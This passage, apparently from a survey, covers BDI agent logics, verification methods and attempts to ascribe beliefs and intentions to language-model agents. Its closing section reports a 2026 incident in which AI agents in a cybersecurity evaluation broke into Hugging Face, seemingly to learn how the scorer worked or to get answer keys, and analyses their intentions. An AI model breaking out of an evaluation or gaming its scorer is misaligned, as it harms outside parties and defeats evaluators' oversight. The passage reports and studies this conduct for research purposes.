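The program does better in all three cases because it stores what each plan is for. If Bobby stored buying food as a subgoal of cooking, it could drop both when the stove broke. But such a program doesn't guarantee coherence. Unless the programmer prevents it, an AgentSpeak agent can pursue two intentions that it can't both carry out, which the database would never allow. Leask's GROVE has some of the advantages of both, because it revises intentions using constraints and preferences on the possible executions of the agent's own plans.

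The hardest change to justify is one in which a new belief changes a desire, which in turn changes an intention. For example, if the laboratory cancels its order while the robot is on its way, the robot should revise its beliefs, stop wanting to deliver the parcel and drop its plan.

The belief-base logic can compute the first two steps. Suppose the robot stores *ordered* and (*ordered* ∧ *delivered*) → good, so that it is realistically attracted to delivering. When it learns ¬*ordered*, it gives up *ordered* and keeps the other formula. Delivering is no longer attractive in the states the robot considers possible, but the logic contains no plan for it to drop. The database contains the plan, but delivery is still possible, so by P5 the robot must carry on. In KARO, the robot could drop the plan once it stopped desiring the delivery, but KARO takes the accessibility relation for desire as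 given.

No logic yet seems to compute all three steps from what an agent stores. Van Zee and colleagues mention that they could have used a finite set of strong beliefs instead of one closed under logical consequence, which would bring their database closer to a belief base. A combined logic would still need a record of which desire each intention serves and a rule for dropping the intention when that desire no longer supports it.

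## Checking an agent against a specification

If the laboratory cancels its order, the delivery robot should drop its plan to deliver the parcel. A designer can write this requirement as:

AG(Bel ¬*ordered* → AF ¬Int *delivered*)

The designer requires that, at every moment on every path, if the robot believes that nobody has ordered the parcel, then sooner or later it doesn't intend to deliver it. The designer can check whether any agent could meet this requirement (satisfiability), whether it is true in a model of the robot (model checking), or whether every possible execution of the robot's code meets it (program checking).

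If the designer's model of an agent is wrong, the agent's code can violate a requirement that is true in the model. Wooldridge called for a computationally grounded semantics, which guards against this mistake by deriving the model from the program.

### How hard satisfiability is

Rao and Georgeff's *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (1998) uses tableaux to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. A tableau is a systematic attempt to build a model for a formula by splitting it into parts and adding the worlds and moments those parts require. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable. The paper also gives complete axioms for a family of BDI logics, which the 1991 paper did not.

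The procedures have no greater complexity than the temporal logic inside the BDI logic, because reasoning about time already takes so long that belief, desire and intention add little to the worst case. The worst case takes exponential time for CTL, which Cao's logic also uses, and doubly exponential time for CTL*, which lets temporal operators combine freely. As a rough guide, if n is 10, then 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2 to the power of 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

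The basic BDI logic over CTL* also translates into the μ-calculus, a standard logic for concurrent programs. The translation treats "is accessible by belief" as another kind of step between states, alongside "comes next in time". AG φ then denotes the largest set of states in which φ is true and every step in time leads to a state in the set. The translation led to the first axioms for Rao and Georgeff's full theory, and it lets designers use existing tools for concurrent programs.

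The μ-calculus can express more than the BDI logic, yet deciding satisfiability for it takes only exponential time, as for CTL. However, translating BDI formulas into it makes some of them far longer, which cancels the time saved.

These results concern logics without quantifiers over objects. Cohen and Levesque's logic and Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic both have such quantifiers, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of either is satisfiable.

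Model checking seems to require much less computation. Rao and Georgeff showed in *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems* (1993) that it takes linear time for one of their logics and polynomial time for another. But such results measure time relative to the size of the model, so they help only if somebody can write the model down.

### Why nobody can list the states

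De Lima and colleagues illustrate the problem with a card game in which four players each hold five of fifty cards. A model needs at least one state for every way of dealing the hands. The first player can have any 5 of the 50 cards, the second any 5 of the remaining 45, and so on:

C(50, 5) × C(45, 5) × C(40, 5) × C(35, 5) = 2,118,760 × 1,221,759 × 658,008 × 324,632 ≈ 5.5 × 10²³

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cards from n. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need about 17 million years to examine them all. The calculation assumes that all the cards are different. Hanabi, the game that de Lima and colleagues mention, has duplicate cards, so it has fewer distinct deals, but still far too many to list.

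### Turning the question into a Boolean formula

De Lima and colleagues avoid the list by taking as input only the actual state, a finite vocabulary for each agent and the formula to check. Their algorithm translates these into a quantified Boolean formula, which contains only true-or-false variables, connectives such as "not" and "and", and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all values of") and ∃ ("for some values of").

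Suppose the robot's vocabulary is {*charging* → *full*, *full* → good}. Five variables then describe a state:

- p is true if the robot stores *charging* → *full*.
- q is true if the robot stores *full* → good.
- c, f and g are true if *charging*, *full* and good are true.

A second state needs its own copies, p′, q′, c′, f′ and g′. Let the robot store both formulas in the actual state, so p and q are true, and let c, f and g be false. To check the belief formula □(*charging* → good), the algorithm builds the translation in three steps:

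1. Implicit belief is about every state the robot considers possible, so the translation starts with ∀p′q′c′f′g′.
2. A state is possible for the robot if everything it stores is true there. Call this condition E. It is (p → (c′ → f′)) ∧ (q → (f′ → g′)).
3. In each of these states, *charging* → good has to be true, which is c′ → g′.

The result is:

∀p′q′c′f′g′ (E → (c′ → g′))

Since p and q are true, E reduces to (c′ → f′) ∧ (f′ → g′), which implies c′ → g′. The formula is true for all 32 combinations of values, so the robot implicitly believes that charging brings a reward.

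The attraction formula Att *charging* requires every charging state to be attractive. The only desire in this vocabulary is for *full*, so a state is attractive if q ∧ f′ is true, and the translation is:

∀p′q′c′f′g′ (c′ → (q ∧ f′))

This is false, because c′ can be true while f′ is false, as in the earlier example of the broken cable. For realistic attraction, the algorithm replaces c′ with c′ ∧ E, and the formula becomes true.

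The algorithm needs another copy of the variables for each nested operator. To check what the robot believes about the technician's beliefs, it uses three copies, one for the actual state and one for each level of belief. It can try values one variable at a time and reuse the same memory for each attempt.

De Lima and colleagues prove that this model-checking problem is PSPACE-complete, as is satisfiability in Lorini's 2018 logic of belief. It remains so even with a single agent and formulas whose only attitude is implicit belief. This is consistent with Rao and Georgeff's linear-time result because a short description can stand for an exponentially larger model. The designer doesn't have to write out that model, but the computer may still need a long search.

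For the card game, 200 atomic sentences are enough to say which player holds which card. They allow 2²⁰⁰ combinations of truth values, many more than the number of deals, so the players would have to store the rules of the game as beliefs. A designer could still write all of this down.

### From one child to sixty

De Lima and colleagues implemented the method and tested it on a version of Bob's untidy room with several children. Each child stores four formulas. Three are as before, and the other is that tidying is tiring if no other child helps. The program checked whether every child realistically prefers "if I tidy, somebody else does too" to tidying alone. They ran it on a MacBook Air with a 1.6 GHz dual-core processor.

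| Children | Atomic sentences | States, as published | States in the context, as defined | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2¹⁸ | 2¹⁰ | 0.07 |
| 10 | 60 | 2¹⁸⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.19 |
| 20 | 120 | 2³⁶⁰ | 2²⁰⁰ | 0.57 |
| 40 | 240 | 2⁷²⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁰ | 2.38 |
| 60 | 360 | 2¹⁰⁸⁰ | 2⁶⁰⁰ | 5.67 |

The published figures are too high because they count three Boolean variables for each formula in the vocabulary. Under the definition of the context, each formula is either in the child's base or not, so it needs only one variable. Even the corrected figures are far too large for any computer to list every case, but the experiment does show that the method can avoid doing so.

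The times grow roughly with the square of the number of children, which is about as fast as the input grows, since each child's belief about tidying mentions all the others. But this is an easy case for the method. The problem reaches its full difficulty only when attitudes are nested, and this formula has no nesting, so two copies of the variables are enough. The children also have the same four beliefs, apart from their names. A scenario where each robot stores hundreds of formulas and reasons about what the others believe could take far longer, and these times don't indicate how much longer.

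The implementation covers only the static language, so it can't check the effect of the mother's threats and promises, which was the point of the original example.

The formula is also weaker than de Lima and colleagues' description of it, which is that each child prefers being helped to tidying alone. "If I tidy, somebody else does too" is the negation of "I tidy alone", so it is also true when the child doesn't tidy. The stronger claim is true as well, because tidying with help guarantees neither a reward nor a punishment, while tidying alone guarantees being tired.

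### Reading attitudes from a program

None of this checks an agent's code, which requires a tool that can find beliefs, goals and intentions in the states of a running program. BDI languages store these in different ways. *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*, by Dennis, Farwer, Bordini, Michael Fisher and Wooldridge, presents an intermediate language, the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), designed so that one model checker could serve several BDI languages. A compiler translates each language into AIL, so results about the translated program apply to the original only if the compiler is correct.

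An AIL agent believes a formula if it matches one in its belief base or follows by the agent's inference rules. Its goals and intentions are in a structure like this one, for a robot on its way to the laboratory:

| Event | Condition | Deed |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve *delivered* | The robot believes it has the parcel | Take the lift |
| Achieve *delivered* | None | Hand over the parcel |

The deeds are what the robot still has to do, and the event beside each deed shows what the deed is for. A further column, left out here, holds the values of variables. The outstanding goals are those in the event column. The agent removes an achievement goal only once it believes it has achieved that goal.

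The names of these structures can be misleading. AIL also stores new perceptions as intentions with no deeds, so if every such entry counted as an intention, the robot would count as intending the trolley it has just noticed. The definition of intending therefore has to select only the entries that contain a goal and a plan to achieve it.

Belief needs similar care. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan write in *BDI Agent Architectures* that many BDI languages store only positive facts, and that an agent implicitly believes something is false if it can't derive it. A robot without information about the lift then believes that the lift isn't working, whereas in the possible-worlds model it had no opinion. For such a robot, it makes no difference whether a requirement uses Bel ¬*lift* or ¬Bel *lift*. *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs* takes the same view of inference as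 Alechina and Logan, and uses a theorem prover to prove properties of the program instead of exploring its states.

### A check of a small program

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it for robots in dangerous places because it exhaustively checks the same code the agent will run. The check happens before the robot is in use, so it doesn't slow the robot down. Requirements are written in temporal logic with added operators for attitudes such as belief. For example, one requirement might be that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location.

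A simplified delivery program shows what such a check involves. The robot has the goal *delivered* and follows two rules. If it doesn't believe that it is at the laboratory, it moves on, and if it does believe this, it hands over the parcel. The program has three states:

| State | What the robot believes | What it does | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | It isn't at the laboratory | Moves on | s₁ or s₂ |
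| s₂ | It is at the laboratory | Hands over the parcel | s₂ or s₃ |
| s₃ | It has delivered the parcel | Nothing | s₃ |

One requirement is that the robot never hands over the parcel unless it believes it is at the laboratory. This holds because the robot hands over the parcel only in s₂. Another requirement is that the robot eventually believes it has delivered the parcel. This fails because the robot might stay in s₁ forever if its sensors never report the laboratory. The second requirement holds if the designer assumes that moving on and handing over both eventually succeed, but that assumption is about the building, and the program can't guarantee it.

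Here the check takes five transitions. Larger programs quickly require more work, because each independent yes-or-no belief can double the number of states, and twenty such beliefs can multiply it by about a million. Ten robots that each run the three-state program have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint states.

### Verified decisions and the physical world

Suppose the robot's sensors mistake the storeroom for the laboratory. The program goes from s₁ to s₂, hands over the parcel and ends in s₃, so it meets both requirements even though the parcel is in the storeroom. The check is correct, but it covers only what the robot believes and decides, while people care about whether the parcel arrives.

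The gap comes from how agent programs connect to their surroundings. In AIL, an action in the outside world affects the program only by succeeding or failing, and perhaps returning values. Motors, corridors and sensor errors aren't in the model unless somebody adds them.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose verifying autonomous systems by combining agent verification with hybrid architectures, in which an agent program makes the high-level decisions and other components handle continuous control. This division is sensible because the decisions are the part where a model checker can cover every case. Engineers still have to test the sensors and motors by other means, and argue that the assumptions made in model checking hold for the real robot.

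### Generating plans from a specification

Another approach is to generate a program from the requirement it must meet. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, presents ATLantis, a tool that generates AgentSpeak plans. The designer describes the environment and states the goal in ATL, the logic of what groups of agents can guarantee. For every combination of things the agent might know or not know, ATLantis uses a model checker to find a strategy and turns it into a plan.

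Léveillé tested the tool on a game with two agents on a grid of four rows and three columns. The agents have to meet at a treasure and mine it together, and each can mine only once. ATLantis produced 11,025 plans for one agent, and the results took just under five minutes to compute.

The size of the grid determines the number of plans. An agent's information about a row is a non-empty set of rows it considers possible. Four rows have 15 such sets, and three columns have 7. Each of the two agents has a row and a column, so there are (15 × 7)² = 11,025 plans. A grid of ten rows and ten columns would give about 1.1 trillion, so the method in its present form suits only very small environments. Léveillé acknowledges that its performance on larger systems is untested.

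A more serious problem is that an uncertain agent may not be able to rely on the plans. On Léveillé's account, a formula holds if the goal is attainable in each state that the agent can't tell apart, even if the states require different actions. The robot at the keypad is in this situation because it doesn't know which code to enter. An uncertain agent needs a strategy that prescribes the same action in all the states it can't distinguish, which the ATL literature usually calls a uniform strategy. Léveillé instead uses "uniform" to mean that only one strategy exists, and set the tool to ignore uniform strategies in the game.

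The agents also barely commit to their plans. Whenever an agent's beliefs change, it drops all its intentions, selects a new plan and carries out the first action. At one point an agent walks into the edge of the grid and stays where it is, because its new plan begins with a pointless step. Each plan leads to the treasure if the agent follows it to the end, but an agent that keeps switching plans isn't guaranteed to get there, although the two agents in the example did.

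Other limits come from the model checker and the model. ATLantis assumes that only one agent is uncertain and the others know everything. The environment must also be deterministic, and any mistake in the designer's description of it carries over into the plans.

### Testing by simulation

A simulation can include delays and movement that a model of the agent's decisions leaves out. It covers only the runs that somebody tries, so it can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. It can also mislead if the simulated agent differs from the deployed one. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) therefore connected a BDI language to a simulator so that the same agent code runs in simulation and in deployment.

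Their test case is a group of drones that have to keep a circular formation around a moving leader. Each drone repeatedly senses its surroundings, deliberates and acts. Baiardi and colleagues simulated this cycle at three levels of detail:

- All the drones complete a full cycle together.
- Each drone completes its own cycle as a single event.
- Each phase of each drone's cycle is a separate event, so other drones can move while one is still deliberating.

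Each configuration ran 100 times. With one cycle per second and no variation in timing between drones, the formation held in the two coarser simulations. When each phase was a separate event, the drones strayed much further from their positions and held formation only at two cycles per second. With moderate variation in timing, even the simulation that treated each whole cycle as one event showed errors at one cycle per second.

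The program was deliberately simple and relied on the drones staying synchronized, so the size of the effect may not carry over to better programs. But the delays that broke the formation also matter for model checking, because a model that treats each agent's cycle as one indivisible step would leave them out.

Baiardi and colleagues also ran the code outside the simulator, and the errors resembled those in the most detailed simulation. The drones in this test were threads on a desktop computer, with software tracking their positions, although the researchers call it a real-world deployment. The test supports the finding about timing, but not any claim about wind, radio interference or real motors. They suggest that a designer who finds such a failure either change the program or require drones that can run it at a minimum frequency.

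## Applying these logics to agents built on language models

Model checkers for BDI software look up an agent's beliefs and intentions in its data structures. An agent built on a language model may have no data structures that record them. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To turn it into an agent, developers give it a description of a situation, run the command it writes, add the result to the description and repeat. Nobody has labelled any of the network's numerical weights as a belief or a goal.

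Suppose a designer adds a language model to the delivery robot. The designer can use the model only to translate incoming emails into formulas, which a BDI program then stores in its belief base. The designer can still verify that program, but not that the model translated the emails correctly. Alternatively, the designer can let the model choose the robot's movements. The robot then has no belief base to inspect, so anyone who claims that it believes the door is open is ascribing that belief, and has to explain what would make the ascription true.

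### The case for ascribing attitudes

John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. His simplest example is a thermostat, which can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, although we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. McCarthy thought that ascription is most straightforward when we know a machine's structure, but that it is most useful for machines we can't understand that way.

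In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that a system has particular beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has them and will act rationally on them. For example, one could predict a chess program's next move from its code, but it is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and knows the position, and then look for a good move.

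*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies Dennett's approach to language models, but finds it harder to use with them than with people or animals. A model's beliefs change easily with the text it receives, and a model readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Suppose the robot turns back after reading "You are a courier who thinks the laboratory is shut". It may believe that the laboratory is shut, or it may be playing a courier who believes this.

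### Several explanations for one action

An ascribed belief predicts an action only in combination with a goal, and different combinations can predict the same action. Let *lab* mean that the robot goes to the laboratory. Here are two hypotheses about why it turns towards the laboratory at a junction:

- Goal *delivered* ∧ Bel(*lab* ↔ *delivered*)
- Goal *charged* ∧ Bel(*lab* ↔ *charged*)

In words, either the robot wants to deliver the parcel and believes it will do so if and only if it goes to the laboratory, or it wants to charge and believes it will charge if and only if it goes there. If agents do what they believe will achieve their goals, the turn follows from either formula, so watching the robot make it repeatedly wouldn't help to decide between them.

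Now someone convinces the robot that the only working charger is at the dock.

| Goal | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|
| *delivered* | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| *charged* | Laboratory | Dock |

If the robot still goes to the laboratory, it wasn't going there to charge. But it may want the parcel to get lost and believe that the laboratory loses everything it receives. Or it may want to please whoever is watching and believe that this person wants the parcel delivered. Further tests could rule out these explanations, but someone could then propose another goal and belief that together explain what the robot does.

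Philosophers often respond with a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should assume that most of an agent's beliefs are true, at least about obvious matters. This counts against the interpretation in which the robot has the strange belief about the laboratory, but not the one in which it wants to please, since someone may really be watching.

### Testing for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, thought that the behaviour of language models was too limited to reveal their beliefs, and proposed looking inside the network. They give four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like:

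- Accuracy: it is mostly correct on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it is consistent, works for negations and conjunctions, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: one method of decoding it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model's output depends on it in the way that output should depend on belief.

A representation can meet each of these criteria to varying degrees. Only coherence resembles the axioms for belief. KD45 allows an agent to be wrong about every fact in its surroundings, so accuracy isn't a law of belief. Accuracy instead gives researchers evidence that they have found the model's beliefs.

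Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a classifier has detected truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, small separate models that read the network's internal activity and classify sentences as true or false. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had apparently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

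The use criterion brings back the problem of goals, because researchers can't say exactly how a model's output should depend on a belief without assuming what the model is trying to do. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would write different things.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the models for three judgments of how likely something was and 13 yes-or-no decisions that depended on it.

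Their hypothesis is that one number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, accounts for all 16 outputs. For each decision they assume:

logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*), with *b* > 0

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and each question has its own *a* and *b*. The condition on *b* means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without this condition, a single number could encode any behaviour, so calling it a belief would be meaningless.

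After estimating *a* and *b* on some cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from part of the model's answers and predicted the rest. The predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50% for guessing, but were much worse for weaker models. Asking the best models outright for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of inferring *z* from all the other answers.

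This is good evidence that belief is a useful notion for these models, at least in one-off decisions. It is much weaker evidence about their goals, because 12 of the 13 decisions specified a threshold, a penalty for each kind of error or the odds of a bet. Someone who maximizes expected payoff should decide the same way given a threshold of one third, misses penalized twice as heavily as false alarms, or a bet at 2:1. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion, so here too a difference in behaviour could come from the model's preferences.

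### From measurements to formulas

Someone has to decide which system Bel *open* is about before it can be true or false of a learned system. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two running copies of a model can therefore have different beliefs about the same case, so the formula has to name a particular copy at a particular moment.

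A second decision is where to put the threshold, since Bel *open* is true or false while measured belief comes in degrees. Suppose the robot believes whatever it considers at least 90% likely. If it gives probability 0.9 to the door being open and 0.9 to the lift working, and treats these as independent, it gives only 0.81 to both. It then believes each but not their conjunction. A KD45 agent that believes two things also believes their conjunction, so KD45 doesn't describe the robot's beliefs. The same problem arises for every threshold above 0 and below 1. A designer would have to reason with probabilities directly or use an operator that isn't closed under conjunction, such as explicit belief.

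For goals, even methods of measurement are mostly missing. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls for methods that interpret a network in terms of attitudes to propositions. Finding active concepts isn't enough, because if *parcel* and *laboratory* are active in the robot's network, the robot may believe that the parcel is in the laboratory, want it there or merely be supposing that it is.

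The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, which means continuously recording a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain move wins, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be infinite, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests, among other options, logging only the attitudes that are currently active.

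Such a log would resemble a belief base, with the semantics computing the implicit beliefs. But a belief base also contains stored information that the agent isn't using, which the log would omit. Suppose the robot's log contains "the lift is broken", while its knowledge that the lift is the only way to the dock is inactive in its weights. The robot's implicit belief that it can't reach the dock would then not be computed from the log.

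Chalmers reviews four existing methods:

| Method | An example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing finds the activity that a particular answer depends on | Researchers located "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in a model and changed it to Rome, and the model then recommended flying to Rome to see it | Asked to name a tower in Rome, the model doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower" |
| Probes decode propositions from activity | A probe read the positions of pieces in the board game Othello, and changing the activity changed the model's moves | Researchers must already know which propositions are true |
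| Sparse auto-encoders split activity into separate features | One with 34 million features found concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge | It finds mostly concepts, not propositions |
| Chain of thought has the model write out its reasoning | The text can state goals and probabilities directly | The text is often inaccurate or incomplete |

Of these, only written reasoning has an obvious extension to goals. Researchers can train a probe for belief on sentences they know to be true or false, but to train one for goals, they would first need examples of goals they know the model has.

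### Causal definitions of intention

Some researchers define intention by what would change an agent's decision, which avoids having to find intentions inside the network. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose that, roughly, an agent that does *a* intends φ if it would not have done *a* had *a* made no difference to whether φ occurred. They represent the agent by a probability distribution over causal models and a utility for each outcome, and determine what it would have done by assuming that it maximizes expected utility.

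Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it hits one man. They would still have pulled the lever if doing so hadn't affected the man, so they don't intend to hit him. In another version, the side track leads back to the five people, and only hitting the man stops the trolley. If pulling the lever made no difference to whether the trolley hit him, it wouldn't save the five either, so here they do intend to hit him.

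Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition. They object that under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, an agent can intend outcomes it doesn't believe it can influence. In their own version, a setting is one way that everything random could turn out. An agent intends to cause outcomes *o* in setting *e* by doing *a* if there is an alternative action *a′* for which:

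1. There is a set of outcomes *y* that includes *o*, and a set of settings *w* that includes *e*, such that *a* causes *y* in *w*.
2. A guarantee that *a′* would also cause *y* in *w* would make *a′* just as good for the agent as *a*.
3. No smaller part of *y* and *w* would be enough to make *a′* just as good.

The larger set *y* covers agents who act for several reasons. In one of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, and no single reason would have been enough. She intends all three outcomes. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but condition 3 excludes this from the outcomes she intends.

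In another example, a man sets fire to his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him, starting the fire is worth -2, and he doesn't care about the car, so setting the fire is worth 8 overall. If he were guaranteed the payout anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is better than setting the fire, so he intends to get the payout. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, which is worse than setting the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

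The BDI logics need more information to give a verdict on the car.

| Account | Does he intend to destroy the car? |
|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | Yes, if he goes on believing until the fire that it will destroy the car |
| Rao and Georgeff | Only if the car is destroyed in every intention world, which depends on the worlds the designer includes |
| Khaitovich and Özgün | Only if the car belongs to the problem he is solving |
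| Ward and colleagues | No, because the certain loss of the car wouldn't make doing nothing just as good |

The causal definition gives the best answer here, without needing a designer to mark the car as a side effect. It also correctly counts means as intended. A robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans, because if it were sure to have them anyway, it could skip that step.

Welcome side effects are harder. Suppose the man dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 3 to him. The fire is now worth 11, while doing nothing would be worth only 10 if he got the payout anyway. Doing nothing would be at least as good only if he got the payout and the car was also destroyed, so he intends both. If the loss of the car were worth only 1 to him, the fire would be worth 9. Getting the payout anyway would then be enough to make doing nothing at least as good, and he wouldn't intend to destroy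 the car. In both cases he would have started the fire for the payout alone. If he also made no plans to ensure that the car burns, and has no inclination to try again if it survives, then by Bratman's criteria he doesn't intend to destroy the car in either case.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they define the intention with which an agent acts, not an intention for the future. Their definition can identify why the robot is waiting for the lift, but not when it may give up on the delivery.

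Ward and colleagues consider BDI frameworks unsuitable for learned systems, partly because these frameworks usually treat intention as primitive. Cohen and Levesque define it, but in terms of choices that are just as hard to find in a neural network. Ward and colleagues also define intention behaviourally, by how an agent adapts when someone changes its environment. For example, an engineer could arrange for a colleague to deliver the parcel, tell the robot, and see whether it still goes to the laboratory.

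The behavioural definition agrees with the original one if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. A language model may not meet these conditions. It might not believe the engineer, or it might carry on because its instructions mention a delivery.

### Hybrids with stored attitudes

Designers can avoid some of these problems by storing the attitudes outside the language model. A BDI agent typically senses its surroundings, revises its beliefs, generates options, filters them into intentions and selects plans. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* surveys systems in which a learned component does one or more of these jobs. The systems were found by running four queries on five bibliographic search engines and checking the first five pages of results for each.

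They worry about "eliminativism", in which developers treat notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary because a language model seems to work without them. They think this may be harmless in simple systems with few agents, but that it undermines the engineering of larger ones.

The survey also covers agents not called BDI agents, such as those that keep a written description of the world for a language model to read. It treats this text as a belief base, which is reasonable for explicit belief because anyone can check whether the text contains a given sentence. The mapping fits implicit belief less well, because implicit belief depends on every stored formula and a language model can overlook a sentence in its text.

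In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) provide a formal vocabulary for describing agents. They designed it around 18 questions: five about agents and their mental states, six about how these states arise, four about goals and plans, and three about time. One of these questions, which desire an intention fulfils, can't be answered from Van Zee and colleagues' database of dated actions.

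They test the vocabulary in two ways. First, they give it to language models along with MS-LaTTE, a dataset about everyday tasks, and examine whether it helps the models detect inconsistencies, describe mental states coherently and answer the 18 questions. Second, a reasoning platform called SEMAS uses the vocabulary to convert web data into an agent's beliefs and back.

The SEMAS agent's beliefs are the ones it stores, so formulas about them are true or false. The test with language models measures how well they describe mental states. A model can coherently describe a robot's intention to deliver a parcel without intending anything itself.

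### Belief, desire and intention as labels

In some systems, the terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" only organize a language model's input. In *From Blueprint to Reality*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulate a society of older people to study how trust and social ties affect cooperation. An agent's "belief" combines facts such as its education with cues from the current round, its "desire" is a motivation such as recognition from its family, and its "intention" combines these with its memory. A language model uses all of this to produce an action. The system doesn't require an agent's intentions to be consistent or to persist.

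The labelled information affects the results. In a simulation with 20 agents and 25 rounds, removing the belief-desire-intention component reduced the cooperation rate by 71.6%. Across eight scenarios, the agents' willingness to adopt new technology correlated at 0.974 with the answers of 20 real older adults. But these are group averages, and the agents matched people less closely within groups. Among those with low socioeconomic status, 16.7% of the agents and 33.3% of the people switched to adopting when only trust improved.

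None of this shows that the agents have intentions in the sense of the BDI logics. After an agent accepts a proposal to cooperate, a separate output of the language model determines whether it actually cooperates, so nothing makes cooperating a persistent goal.

In another simulation with 200 agents, Ling and colleagues found that agents reversed decisions to adopt a technology about 51 times over 25 rounds. They treat these reversals as contradictions, but a single-minded agent could reverse a decision after learning that it can't use the technology, and an open-minded agent could do so because it no longer wants the technology. To tell whether a reversal breaks a commitment, they would need to know what the agent believed and wanted at the time.

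### What the agents in a 2026 incident were trying to achieve

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

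Let *scorer* mean that an agent knows how the scorer works, *answers* that it has the answer keys, and *access* that it gets into the company's systems. The two explanations are:

- Int *scorer* ∧ Bel(*access* → *scorer*)
- Int *answers* ∧ Bel(*access* → *answers*)

Both predict an attempt to break in. Ward and colleagues' definition makes the difference between them precise. If staying inside the evaluation would have been just as good for the agent had it been able to learn how the scorer worked without breaking in, then it intended to learn about the scorer. If it would also have needed the answer keys, it intended to get both. Understanding the scorer may have been a means to a higher score, in which case the agent intended the higher score too.

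A formal specification would also have to state whose intention it is. About 500 agents didn't join the attack, so an intention of "the agents" can't mean an intention of every agent. And 700 separate intentions don't amount to a joint commitment, because in Levesque, Cohen and Nunes's account that also depends on what the members believe about one another.

Some of the designer's requirements can be checked without knowing what the agents intended. Let *outside* mean that an agent is acting outside the evaluation. The agents violated the requirement AG ¬*outside* regardless of what they wanted, and investigators could establish this from the agents' actions alone. Only requirements about intention, such as AG ¬Int *answers*, need a finding about what the agents intended.

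No specification could have shown which explanation was true. The agents' written reasoning is evidence, but it can be inaccurate or leave out what mattered. Investigators could rerun the evaluation with the scorer explained in advance, but that would test new copies of the model, which might reach different beliefs than the copies that broke in.
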